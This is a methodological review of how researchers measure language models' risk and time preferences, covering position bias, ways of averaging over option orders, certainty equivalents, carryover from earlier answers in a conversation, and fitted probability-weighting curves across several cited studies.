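Most choices between risky options have no correct answer, which makes it hard to distinguish a weak preference from a failure to compare the options. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, used choices in which some answers are clearly wrong. They asked 30 models to choose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum, from $100,000 to $500,000, in ten years. Most questions stated a time horizon within which the investment had to pay out. With a horizon of one, two or five years, only the smaller sum arrives in time.

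Each model answered 960 questions, covering every combination of nine horizons and a condition with no horizon, three sizes of the larger sum, eight descriptions of the situation, two sets of labels and both orders of the options. Each horizon therefore has 48 pairs of questions that differ only in the order of the options. The table shows how often two of the models made the same choice in both orders, and how often they chose the larger, later sum overall.

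| Horizon | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, same choice in both orders | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, later sum | GPT-5.4, same choice in both orders | GPT-5.4, later sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None stated | 92% | 96% | 92% | 88% |
| 6 months | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 1 year | 6% | 47% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 years | 0% | 50% | 98% | 1% |
| 5 years | 6% | 53% | 94% | 3% |
| 10 years | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
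| 50 years | 100% | 100% | 73% | 82% |

With a two-year horizon, the Qwen model took whichever option came first, so it chose each sum half the time. That figure alone would not distinguish this pattern from indifference or random answering. Random answers would have matched in about half of the pairs, but the model's never matched. The same model was very consistent at six months and ten years, so a test of order at one horizon would not have revealed how it behaved at another.

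More capable models did better with these horizons, but some showed a strong order effect when the question stated no horizon. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the later sum 94% of the time when it was listed second and 17% when it was listed first. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 100% and 23%. The two models' overall shares for the later sum, 55% and 62%, mostly reflect a tendency to choose the second option rather than mild patience. Claude Opus 4.7 chose the later sum more than 90% of the time in both orders.

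### Whether order effects express indifference

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Utility Engineering* that a model that always answers "A" may be using the letter to indicate that it has no preference. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. For most experiments, they asked each question ten times at a temperature of 1, then repeated it with the options swapped and combined the answers. A model that answers "A" every time in both orders has chosen each outcome half the time, so they record it as indifferent.

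They illustrate the idea with GPT-4o, which answered "A" in both orders when the choice was between $3,000 and a car. It chose the money in both orders when they raised the amount to $10,000, and the car in both orders when they lowered it to $1,000. The model responded to the amounts, and $3,000 was probably closer than $1,000 or $10,000 to the value it placed on a car.

However, a model with a fixed position bias would behave the same way. Let d be its preference for the money over the car in log-odds and b its bias towards the first option. The log-odds of choosing the money are d + b when the money comes first and d − b when it comes second. If d lies between −b and b, the model will usually answer "A" in both orders. The answers therefore show that its preference is weaker than its position bias, but not that it has no preference.

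A small improvement to one option can distinguish between the two explanations. If a model is indifferent between $3,000 and a car, it should prefer $3,100 to the car in both orders. If position is outweighing a real preference, an extra $100 will often make no difference. The amounts in the GPT-4o example are too far apart for this test.

Mazeika and colleagues also offer statistical evidence. They fitted a utility model to each language model's choices, and it predicted held-out choices markedly more accurately when they combined both orders. This is a good reason to combine them, but it doesn't favor indifference over other explanations of the position bias. A utility model has no term for position, so removing the bias should improve its predictions whatever the cause.

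Buchanan and Foster's results with identical portfolios are better evidence for the claim. If position added a fixed amount to the logit, the bias would be the same for identical and different portfolios. In Qwen 3 (14B), the bias averaged 1.4 in log-odds for the different portfolios used to estimate risk aversion, but the model's score of 0.001 on identical ones implies an average of at least 7.6. Most of the other models whose logits were available also showed a much larger bias with identical portfolios, although Gemma 2 did not. Some models may therefore give a default answer when they detect a tie. But an exact copy is easy to recognise, so they may not do so when different options are equally good.

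The Qwen model's behaviour with the two-year horizon counts against indifference as a general explanation. If the model had taken the horizon into account, it should have chosen the sum that would arrive in time. If it had ignored the horizon and been indifferent between $20,000 in six months and $100,000 in ten years, raising the later sum to $500,000 should have changed its choices. But Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that the order effect at these horizons was nearly the same for all three amounts. The model was choosing by position without properly comparing the options, and combining its answers from the two orders would wrongly suggest that it valued the options equally.

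### What averaging over both orders does

Asking each question with the options in both orders is a form of counterbalancing. It works better with language models than with people, because the same model can answer both versions without the first affecting the second. Researchers still have to decide how to combine the answers.

Suppose a model prefers option X to option Y by 1 in log-odds and has a bias of 3 towards whichever option comes first. Without the bias, it would choose X 73% of the time. With X first, the log-odds are 1 + 3 = 4, and it chooses X 98% of the time. With X second, they are 1 − 3 = −2, and it chooses X 12% of the time. The average of these two percentages is 55%, which makes a fairly clear preference look like near-indifference. Averaging the log-odds instead gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1, which recovers the true preference of 73%.

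The table gives other strengths of preference with the same bias.

| Preference for X in log-odds | Share choosing X without bias | X listed first | X listed second | Average of the two shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 95% | 5% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 98% | 12% | 55% |
| 2 | 88% | 99% | 27% | 63% |
| 3 | 95% | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 98% | 100% | 73% | 87% |

Averaging the shares keeps the direction of every preference but makes weak and moderate preferences look much weaker than they are. This also affects fitted utilities. Mazeika and colleagues assume that each outcome's utility varies randomly around a mean, following a bell curve. If the amount of variation is fixed, the difference in mean utility implied by a share of 55% is only about a fifth of that implied by a share of 73%. Strong preferences shrink less, so the relative sizes of the differences also change.

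Lowering the temperature makes the problem worse. It divides the preference and the bias by the same number, so the bias remains three times as large. At a temperature of 0.5, the average share for a preference of 1 falls from 55% to 51%. Near zero, the model always chooses the first option if the preference is weaker than the bias, so the average is 50%. The answers are then consistent within each order but don't show how strong the preference is.

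Buchanan and Foster average the log-odds, which is straightforward when a researcher can read the logits but harder with counted answers. If the true share is 98%, a model asked ten times will give the same answer every time in about five cases out of six, and the observed share of 100% has infinite log-odds. For the models they could only sample, Buchanan and Foster instead fitted one choice model to all the answers, with a constant for the average advantage of the first option. This avoids the infinite values but does not fully capture a bias that varies from question to question.

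Averaging log-odds also assumes that the bias is the same size in both orders, and two answers are not enough to test this. If coming first adds 4 to the log-odds of choosing a gamble but only 2 to the log-odds of choosing a sure amount, the average will be 1 too high for the gamble. Repeating the question in the same two orders produces the same error.

### Why certainty equivalents are safer

Averaging shares distorts the strength of a preference but does not move the point of indifference. If a model values two options equally and has the same bias b in both orders, it chooses a given option with log-odds of b when that option comes first and −b when it comes second. The corresponding shares add up to 100%, so their average is 50%. Any real preference for one option moves the average above or below 50%. Because a certainty equivalent is a point of indifference, both ways of averaging give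 the same one.

Suppose a model values a gamble for $100 at $40, and each extra dollar of the sure amount lowers the log-odds of choosing the gamble by 0.1. If the model also has a log-odds bias of 3 toward the first option, it is equally likely to choose either option when the sure amount is $70 if the gamble comes first, and $10 if it comes second. Assuming linear utility, the gamble's decision weight would appear to be 0.70 in the first case and 0.10 in the second. When the choice shares are averaged across both orders, the gamble's share is 50% at $40, which gives the correct weight of 0.40.

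If the researcher instead offered only a sure $30 and judged the gamble's appeal by how often the model chose it, the result would depend on the method of averaging. The model prefers this gamble to $30 by 1 in log-odds, which corresponds to a share of 73%, but averaging the shares would give 55%. Varying the sure amount until the preference reverses avoids this error.

Position bias makes the certainty equivalent harder to locate. Near indifference, most answers depend on position, so each one gives little information about value. With a bias of 3, estimating the certainty equivalent to a given precision takes about 5.5 times as many answers as it would without bias. The averaged shares also don't follow a logistic curve, because they stay close to 50% over a range of sure amounts. Fitting one can shift the estimate if most of the amounts offered lie on one side of the true value, so the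 researcher should look for the 50% crossing itself.

A bias that differs between the two orders remains a problem for certainty equivalents too. For the gamble with biases of 4 and 2, both methods of averaging would put the certainty equivalent at $50 instead of $40. Such an error could look like probability weighting if the difference between the biases changed with the probability of winning. Pairs with a known answer, such as a certain $100 against a certain $100, can show how strongly a model favours one position. But the bias can be much larger with identical options than with different ones, so subtracting it from the other answers would not be a reliable correction.

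## Earlier questions and answers in the same conversation

Swapping the options removes position bias only within a single question. If a researcher asks all the questions for a weighting curve in one conversation, the model's input for each new answer also includes the earlier questions and its replies to them. If the model's parameters are fixed and the software stores no memory between conversations, an earlier question can affect a later answer only through this input.

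### Starting again for every question

A chat looks continuous because the software sends the whole conversation to the model again with every new message. Goli and Singh (2023), in *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, used this when they asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to choose between smaller rewards soon and larger ones later. They erased the history before each question so that no answer could depend on another. The models sometimes replied to the instructions that an AI has no preferences, so Goli and Singh also edited the history, replacing the first reply with a sentence agreeing to take part.

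A researcher can delete a win from a conversation or insert one that never happened. Neither step is possible with an animal. For example, nobody can return a monkey to the state it was in before it won some juice.

A fresh conversation still has some context. Every question comes with the same instructions and, in Goli and Singh's study, the same invented reply. Some systems also save notes from earlier conversations and add them to new ones. A note about a lost gamble could then appear in a conversation that looks new, so researchers have to clear the notes as well as the history.

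*QSTN* (2025), which describes software for giving questionnaires to language models, lists three ways to present the questions: each in a new context, one after another in the same conversation, or all in one message. Carryover is still possible with a single message because the model writes its answers in order. *SCBO* (2026) points out that in batches of survey questions, later answers can depend on earlier ones.

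### What a conversation can carry forward

Earlier gambles could change the next answer in at least four ways. The model's previous choices remain in the conversation, and it may repeat them. If the researcher reports how the gambles turned out, the model may treat the wins and losses as evidence about the next gamble. Exposure to the probabilities and amounts that tend to come up could produce something like adaptation. Finally, the conversation gets longer, which could affect answers whatever it contains.

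These influences are hard to separate in people and monkeys because they occur together. In a conversation with a language model, each is a piece of text that a researcher can change while keeping the rest. The best measurements so far are of how the model's own earlier answers affect its later ones.

### How one answer changes the next

Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, inserted "Yes" or "No" as a model's answer to one question and then asked it another about the same thing. For example, the first question might be whether chess is a sport and the second whether it is mainly a hobby. The two versions of each conversation differed in a single token, so any difference in the second answer had to come from the inserted one. The experiment covered 22 open-weight models with 0.5 to 73 billion parameters, and 3,600 ordered pairs of questions about 120 activities, foods, animals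 and social groups.

Switching the first answer changed the probability of a "yes" to the second question by an average of 0.06 to 0.71, depending on the model, with a median of 0.09 across models. The direction of the change varied even more, as these examples show.

| Model | Average change in the probability of "yes" | Pairs in which an earlier "yes" made "yes" more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.71 | 100% |
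| Mistral-7B-v0.3, before instruction training | 0.15 | 93% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 0.09 | 48% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.17 | 52% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 0.17 | 12% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.17 | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 0.06 | 36% |

Answering "yes" to one question and then being less likely to answer "yes" to the next can be consistent, since someone who calls chess a sport has a reason to deny that it is mainly a hobby. But all the models answered the same pairs, so the logic of the questions cannot explain why the share ranges from 12% to 100% across models. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the share rose from 12% to 81% when the instructions told the model to answer as a helpful assistant instead of a survey respondent.

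Armstrong traced the effect to one pattern in the numbers each model uses to represent text internally. Removing this pattern left at most 17% of the effect in any model, while removing a random pattern left at least 75% in the 19 instruction-trained models. In principle, a researcher could keep the conversation and remove the influence of past answers. But removing the pattern also changed answers to questions asked on their own. Even the gentlest version of the procedure reversed 34% of these answers in Qwen3-4B and 40% in Qwen3-1.7B.

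### How repeating an answer can bend a weighting curve

Armstrong did not test gambles, but a similar tendency in choices between gambles and sure amounts could produce apparent probability weighting. Suppose a model values a gamble for $100 at its expected value, and each extra dollar of the sure amount lowers the log-odds of gambling by 0.1. Suppose also that its previous choice shifts these log-odds, up by 1 if it gambled and down by 1 if it took the sure amount. The sure amounts, from $0 to $100 in steps of $10, appear in random order.

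In a sequence that repeats questions about a 10% chance, most of the sure amounts are better than the gamble. The model has therefore usually just chosen a sure amount, which makes it more likely to choose one again. With a 90% chance, it has usually just chosen the gamble, which makes it more likely to gamble again. In a mixed sequence, its last choice is equally likely to have been either, so the two effects cancel out. The table gives the resulting certainty equivalents, and those of a model with the opposite tendency, which moves away from its last choice by the same amount.

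| Probability of winning $100 | Mixed sequence, either tendency | Repeated sequence, repeats its last choice | Repeated sequence, moves away from its last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10 | $2 | $16 |
| 30% | $30 | $25 | $33 |
| 50% | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| 70% | $70 | $75 | $67 |
| 90% | $90 | $98 | $84 |

A researcher who assumed linear utility would find S-shaped weighting in the model that repeats its answers and inverse-S-shaped weighting in the one that alternates. Both would weight probabilities correctly in a mixed sequence. This can happen without either model seeing a gamble's outcome or adapting to a range. Armstrong found that the direction of the influence depends on the model and even on the instructions, so a repeated sequence could give opposite curves for two models with the same underlying values.

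### Question order in surveys

The order of two survey questions can change how people answer them. In a 1997 Gallup poll, 50% of respondents called Bill Clinton honest when the question about him came first, and 57% did when it followed one about Al Gore. For Gore, the share was 68% when he came first and 60% when he came second. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) describes this poll and tests whether a language model shows the same kind of effect.

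The test used one model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, and 18 pairs of questions. Kang read the probability of each answer to the first question, inserted each answer in turn, and read the probabilities of the answers to the second. Weighting each of the two branches by the probability of its first answer gives the full distribution of answer pairs without sampling. Kang then repeated the procedure with the questions in reverse order.

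The changes that order made to the two questions total at least 0.3 for 14 of the 18 pairs and less than 0.03 for the other four. This gap comes partly from how certain the model was. In 17 of the 18 pairs, one answer had a probability above 99% in most of the positions measured. The labels also mattered. For 13 pairs, Kang labeled the options A and B and then swapped the letters. In one of these pairs, the total effect of order was 1.36 with one assignment of letters and 0.19 with the other.

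Kang was testing the QQ equality, a regularity in human surveys in which the probability of giving different answers to the two questions is the same whichever question comes first. It held closely in 72 human datasets, but the model violated it in 13 of the 18 pairs. Kang does not take this as evidence about how the model forms its answers, because probabilities so close to 0 and 1 hardly resemble the spread of opinion in a population.

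The same certainty would make carryover hard to see in choices between gambles. Suppose that an earlier answer lowers the log-odds of choosing an option by 2. A model that would otherwise choose it 99.9% of the time would still choose it 99.3% of the time, a change that a researcher who counts answers will probably miss, while a model that would otherwise choose it half the time would choose it only 12% of the time. Armstrong's models also gave their answer to the second question a probability of at least 99% in about two thirds of the pairs. Researchers looking for sequence effects should therefore measure log-odds where possible, or vary the sure amount until the choice is close.

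### Fitted probability weights of language models

Two studies have fitted weighting functions to choices that language models made with earlier answers still in the context. Both use lists of gambles that Tanaka, Camerer and Nguyen designed for a study in Vietnam.

Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-Making Behavior Evaluation Framework for LLMs under Uncertain Context*, gave three commercial models three lists of choices in a fixed order. In each row of the first list, option A offers a 30% chance of $20 and otherwise $5. Option B offers a 10% chance of a prize that grows from $34 to $850 down the list, and otherwise $2. The model states the last row in which it prefers A. The second list works the same way, with chances of 90% and 70%, and the third involves losses. They kept the conversation history across the three lists, then cleared it and started again, 300 times for each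 model. They fitted a power utility function and the one-parameter Prelec curve.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, presented similar rows one at a time to seven models. They put the 35 pairs of gambles in random order and sampled each one 256 times. To imitate a human session, they kept earlier decisions in the context, up to 10 according to their list of settings and up to 15 according to their description of the prompts. They used Tversky and Kahneman's formula,

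w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

Because the two formulas differ, the parameters are not directly comparable. The last two columns of the table convert them into decision weights.

| Study | Model | Fitted parameter | w(0.1) | w(0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | ChatGPT-4-Turbo | 1.18 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| Jia and colleagues | Claude-3-Opus | 0.76 | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| Jia and colleagues | Gemini-1.0-pro | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.87 |
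| Wang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.75 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Wang and colleagues | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 0.58 | 0.19 | 0.68 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3.65 | below 0.01 | 0.76 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.87 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.86 |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-5-Mini | 2.89 | below 0.01 | 0.82 |
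| Wang and colleagues | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.84 |

Seven of the ten curves are inverse-S-shaped, most only mildly. ChatGPT-4-Turbo's curve is mildly S-shaped. The two models with a γ near 3 underweight large probabilities as well as small ones, because this formula doesn't produce an S-shaped curve when γ is that high.

Some of these curves describe the choices badly. Wang and colleagues rejected their fits for Llama and Qwen2.5-14B, where the predicted choice probabilities were off by an average of 33 and 26 percentage points, respectively. Their choice rule also has no free noise parameter, so any difference in how randomly the models choose affects the estimates of utility and weighting.

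Neither study shows what the weights would be in fresh conversations. Wang and colleagues used a random order, which amounts to a mixed sequence, and averaging over many random histories hides any influence a particular history had. Jia and colleagues always presented the two lists in the same order, so clearing the history between repetitions doesn't remove carryover from the first list to the second. The same effect could be present in all 300 runs.

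The weighting parameter is very sensitive to such an effect. A chooser with linear utility and no probability weighting should answer 7 on the first list and 1 on the second. If the 7 already in the conversation led a model to answer 7 again, the two 7s would fit a utility exponent of 0.65 and a Prelec parameter of 0.7. That Prelec parameter gives an ordinary inverse-S weighting curve and is close to the human average of 0.69 that Jia and colleagues use for comparison. Their prompt told the models to treat each lottery as independent of the others, but the study doesn't test whether they did.

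### Whether fresh or continuing conversations count

Some researchers regard a shared conversation as a source of error. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) compared the general principles that models endorse with their choices in specific situations. They sent each prompt separately, and they warn anyone using a chat website to start a new session for each prompt, because a model tends to stay consistent with its earlier answers. On average, the probability of following a given principle differed between the general and specific questions by 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. For the six questions about risk, the gaps were 0.47 and 0.26.

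If Gu and colleagues are right about consistency, asking both kinds of question in one conversation would have made these gaps smaller, but they don't report that comparison. The gaps also have other causes. One general question is whether people care more about looks than money when choosing a partner, while in the matching scenarios the model has to choose a partner as Peter or Kate. A model could answer these differently without contradicting itself.

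The argument for asking questions in one continuing conversation is that people use models this way. Armstrong cites an assistant that answers a series of questions and a grader that scores one item after another. If such a system becomes more cautious after twenty decisions, its behaviour in a fresh conversation is a poor predictor of what it will do for its users. *SCBO* goes further and treats the dependence on earlier answers as useful when a model simulates one survey respondent. A real respondent's answers would be correlated, so letting the model's later answers depend on its earlier ones may make the simulation more realistic.

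A preference measured in a continuing conversation can depend on what came before. It can differ after ten wins, ten losses or an hour of editing spreadsheets, and an average over random histories need not match the preference after any of these. A fresh conversation is the better starting point because other researchers can reproduce it exactly, and because measuring the effect of a history requires a baseline. But it would be a mistake to use it to predict a deployed agent's behaviour without also testing the kinds of history that agent will have.

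### A test with mixed and repeated gambles

The comparison that reversed the two monkeys' weighting curves would be easy to run on a language model. The gambles pay $100 with probabilities from 10% to 90% in steps of 10 percentage points, and the sure amounts run from $0 to $100 in steps of $10. Combining the nine probabilities, eleven sure amounts and both orders of the options gives 198 questions.

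In the fresh version, the researcher asks each question in its own conversation. In the repeated version, each of nine conversations contains the 22 questions about one probability, in random order. In the mixed version, the researcher shuffles all 198 questions and divides them into nine conversations of 22. Every question in the repeated and mixed versions has between 0 and 21 others before it, so the length of the text cannot explain a difference between these two versions. Joining the nine repeated blocks into one long conversation would be closer to the monkey experiment and would show whether the effect of one block lasts into the next.

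Both kinds of continuing conversation have versions with and without outcomes. In the version with outcomes, the computer draws a result whenever the model gambles and adds a line stating what the model won. In the version without them, the computer adds a line of similar length stating only that the answer has been saved. The researcher can also leave the model's own earlier answers in place or substitute others, as Armstrong and Kang did with survey questions. A version that replaces the earlier gambles with unrelated text measures the effect of length. This control is useful because, as Armstrong notes, Laban and colleagues found in 2025 that models perform worse when the details of a task arrive over several turns instead of all at once.

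| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Fresh and mixed | Everything that a varied history adds |
| Fresh and unrelated text | The length of the conversation |
| Mixed and repeated, without outcomes | The set of probabilities seen, together with the model's own answers to them |
| With and without outcomes, in the same kind of sequence | Reactions to wins and losses |
| Own and substituted answers, in the same kind of sequence | The influence of earlier choices |

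Suppose the repeated conversations produce an S-shaped curve when they include no outcomes. If the S disappears when the substituted answers contain equal numbers of gambles and sure amounts, a tendency to repeat earlier choices is the likely cause. If the curve stays the same, adaptation to the probabilities is more plausible. An S that appears only with outcomes would suggest learning from wins and losses. The researcher can then test whether the outcome caused the change by replacing one win in the history with a loss and seeing how the next answer changes.

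If answers are substituted so that half the earlier choices in a block about a 10% chance are gambles, the conversation has to show the model turning down $40 for a gamble worth $10. The model may then imitate someone who seems reckless, or treat the whole conversation as a game. Leaving out the earlier answers avoids this, although a list of unanswered questions is also unusual. If both methods give the same result, neither unusual feature is likely to explain it.

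The researcher should average over both orders of the options and compare certainty equivalents before fitting a curve. If the model's choices are as certain as those in Kang's study, counting answers at $10 steps would locate each decision weight only to within 0.10, which could hide the difference between a straight line and a strong inverse S at the low end. Log-odds solve this where available. Otherwise, the researcher can add sure amounts near the point where the choice changes.

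One full pass takes 1,980 answers: 198 asked fresh, 198 after unrelated text, and 198 for each of the eight combinations of sequence, outcomes and answers. The studies above use most of the necessary techniques, but none compares mixed and repeated gambles.

### Repeated runs and new versions

Jia and colleagues treat each query as if it went to a different human subject, but all 300 runs of a model use the same parameters. Running this test thousands of times could easily produce a tiny p-value, but the extra runs would only give a more precise estimate of how that model answers that prompt, just as more sessions with one monkey tell us more about only that monkey.

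Their results for ChatGPT-4-Turbo show how little this precision covers. The average Prelec parameter was 1.18, with a standard deviation of 0.23 between runs. If the runs are independent draws, the standard error is only about 0.013. But when the prompt asked the model to imagine a person with randomly chosen characteristics, the average fell to 0.85, and the curve changed from an S to an inverse S. (The standard deviation they print for Claude-3-Opus, 0.26, must be a mistake, since all of that model's estimates lie between 0.555 and 0.81.)

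Answers within one conversation are not independent, because they share a history. A study should use many different random orders and treat each whole conversation as one observation in the analysis. Conclusions about language models in general require many models, and related models provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated ones. Armstrong's 22 models come from four families, and several are versions of each other.

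Retest stability also means something different for a model. With the same parameters and text, the log-odds should be the same next year, so a researcher learns nothing new from perfect agreement. The computing can still introduce small differences. Kang found that answers generated in large batches could depart from the model's calculated probabilities, while answers generated one at a time matched them. Rerunning the study's spot checks one at a time did not change their results.

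When the model changes between two tests, that change may explain a difference in the curves. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 share a base model, yet an earlier "yes" made another "yes" more likely in 52% of Armstrong's pairs for one and 12% for the other. Companies sometimes update a model without changing its public name. Goli and Singh guarded against this in 2023 by using dated versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Kang also recorded the exact template that turned each conversation into text. If the old version is still available, the researcher can ask both versions the same questions on the same day to separate a change in the model from a change in the test.
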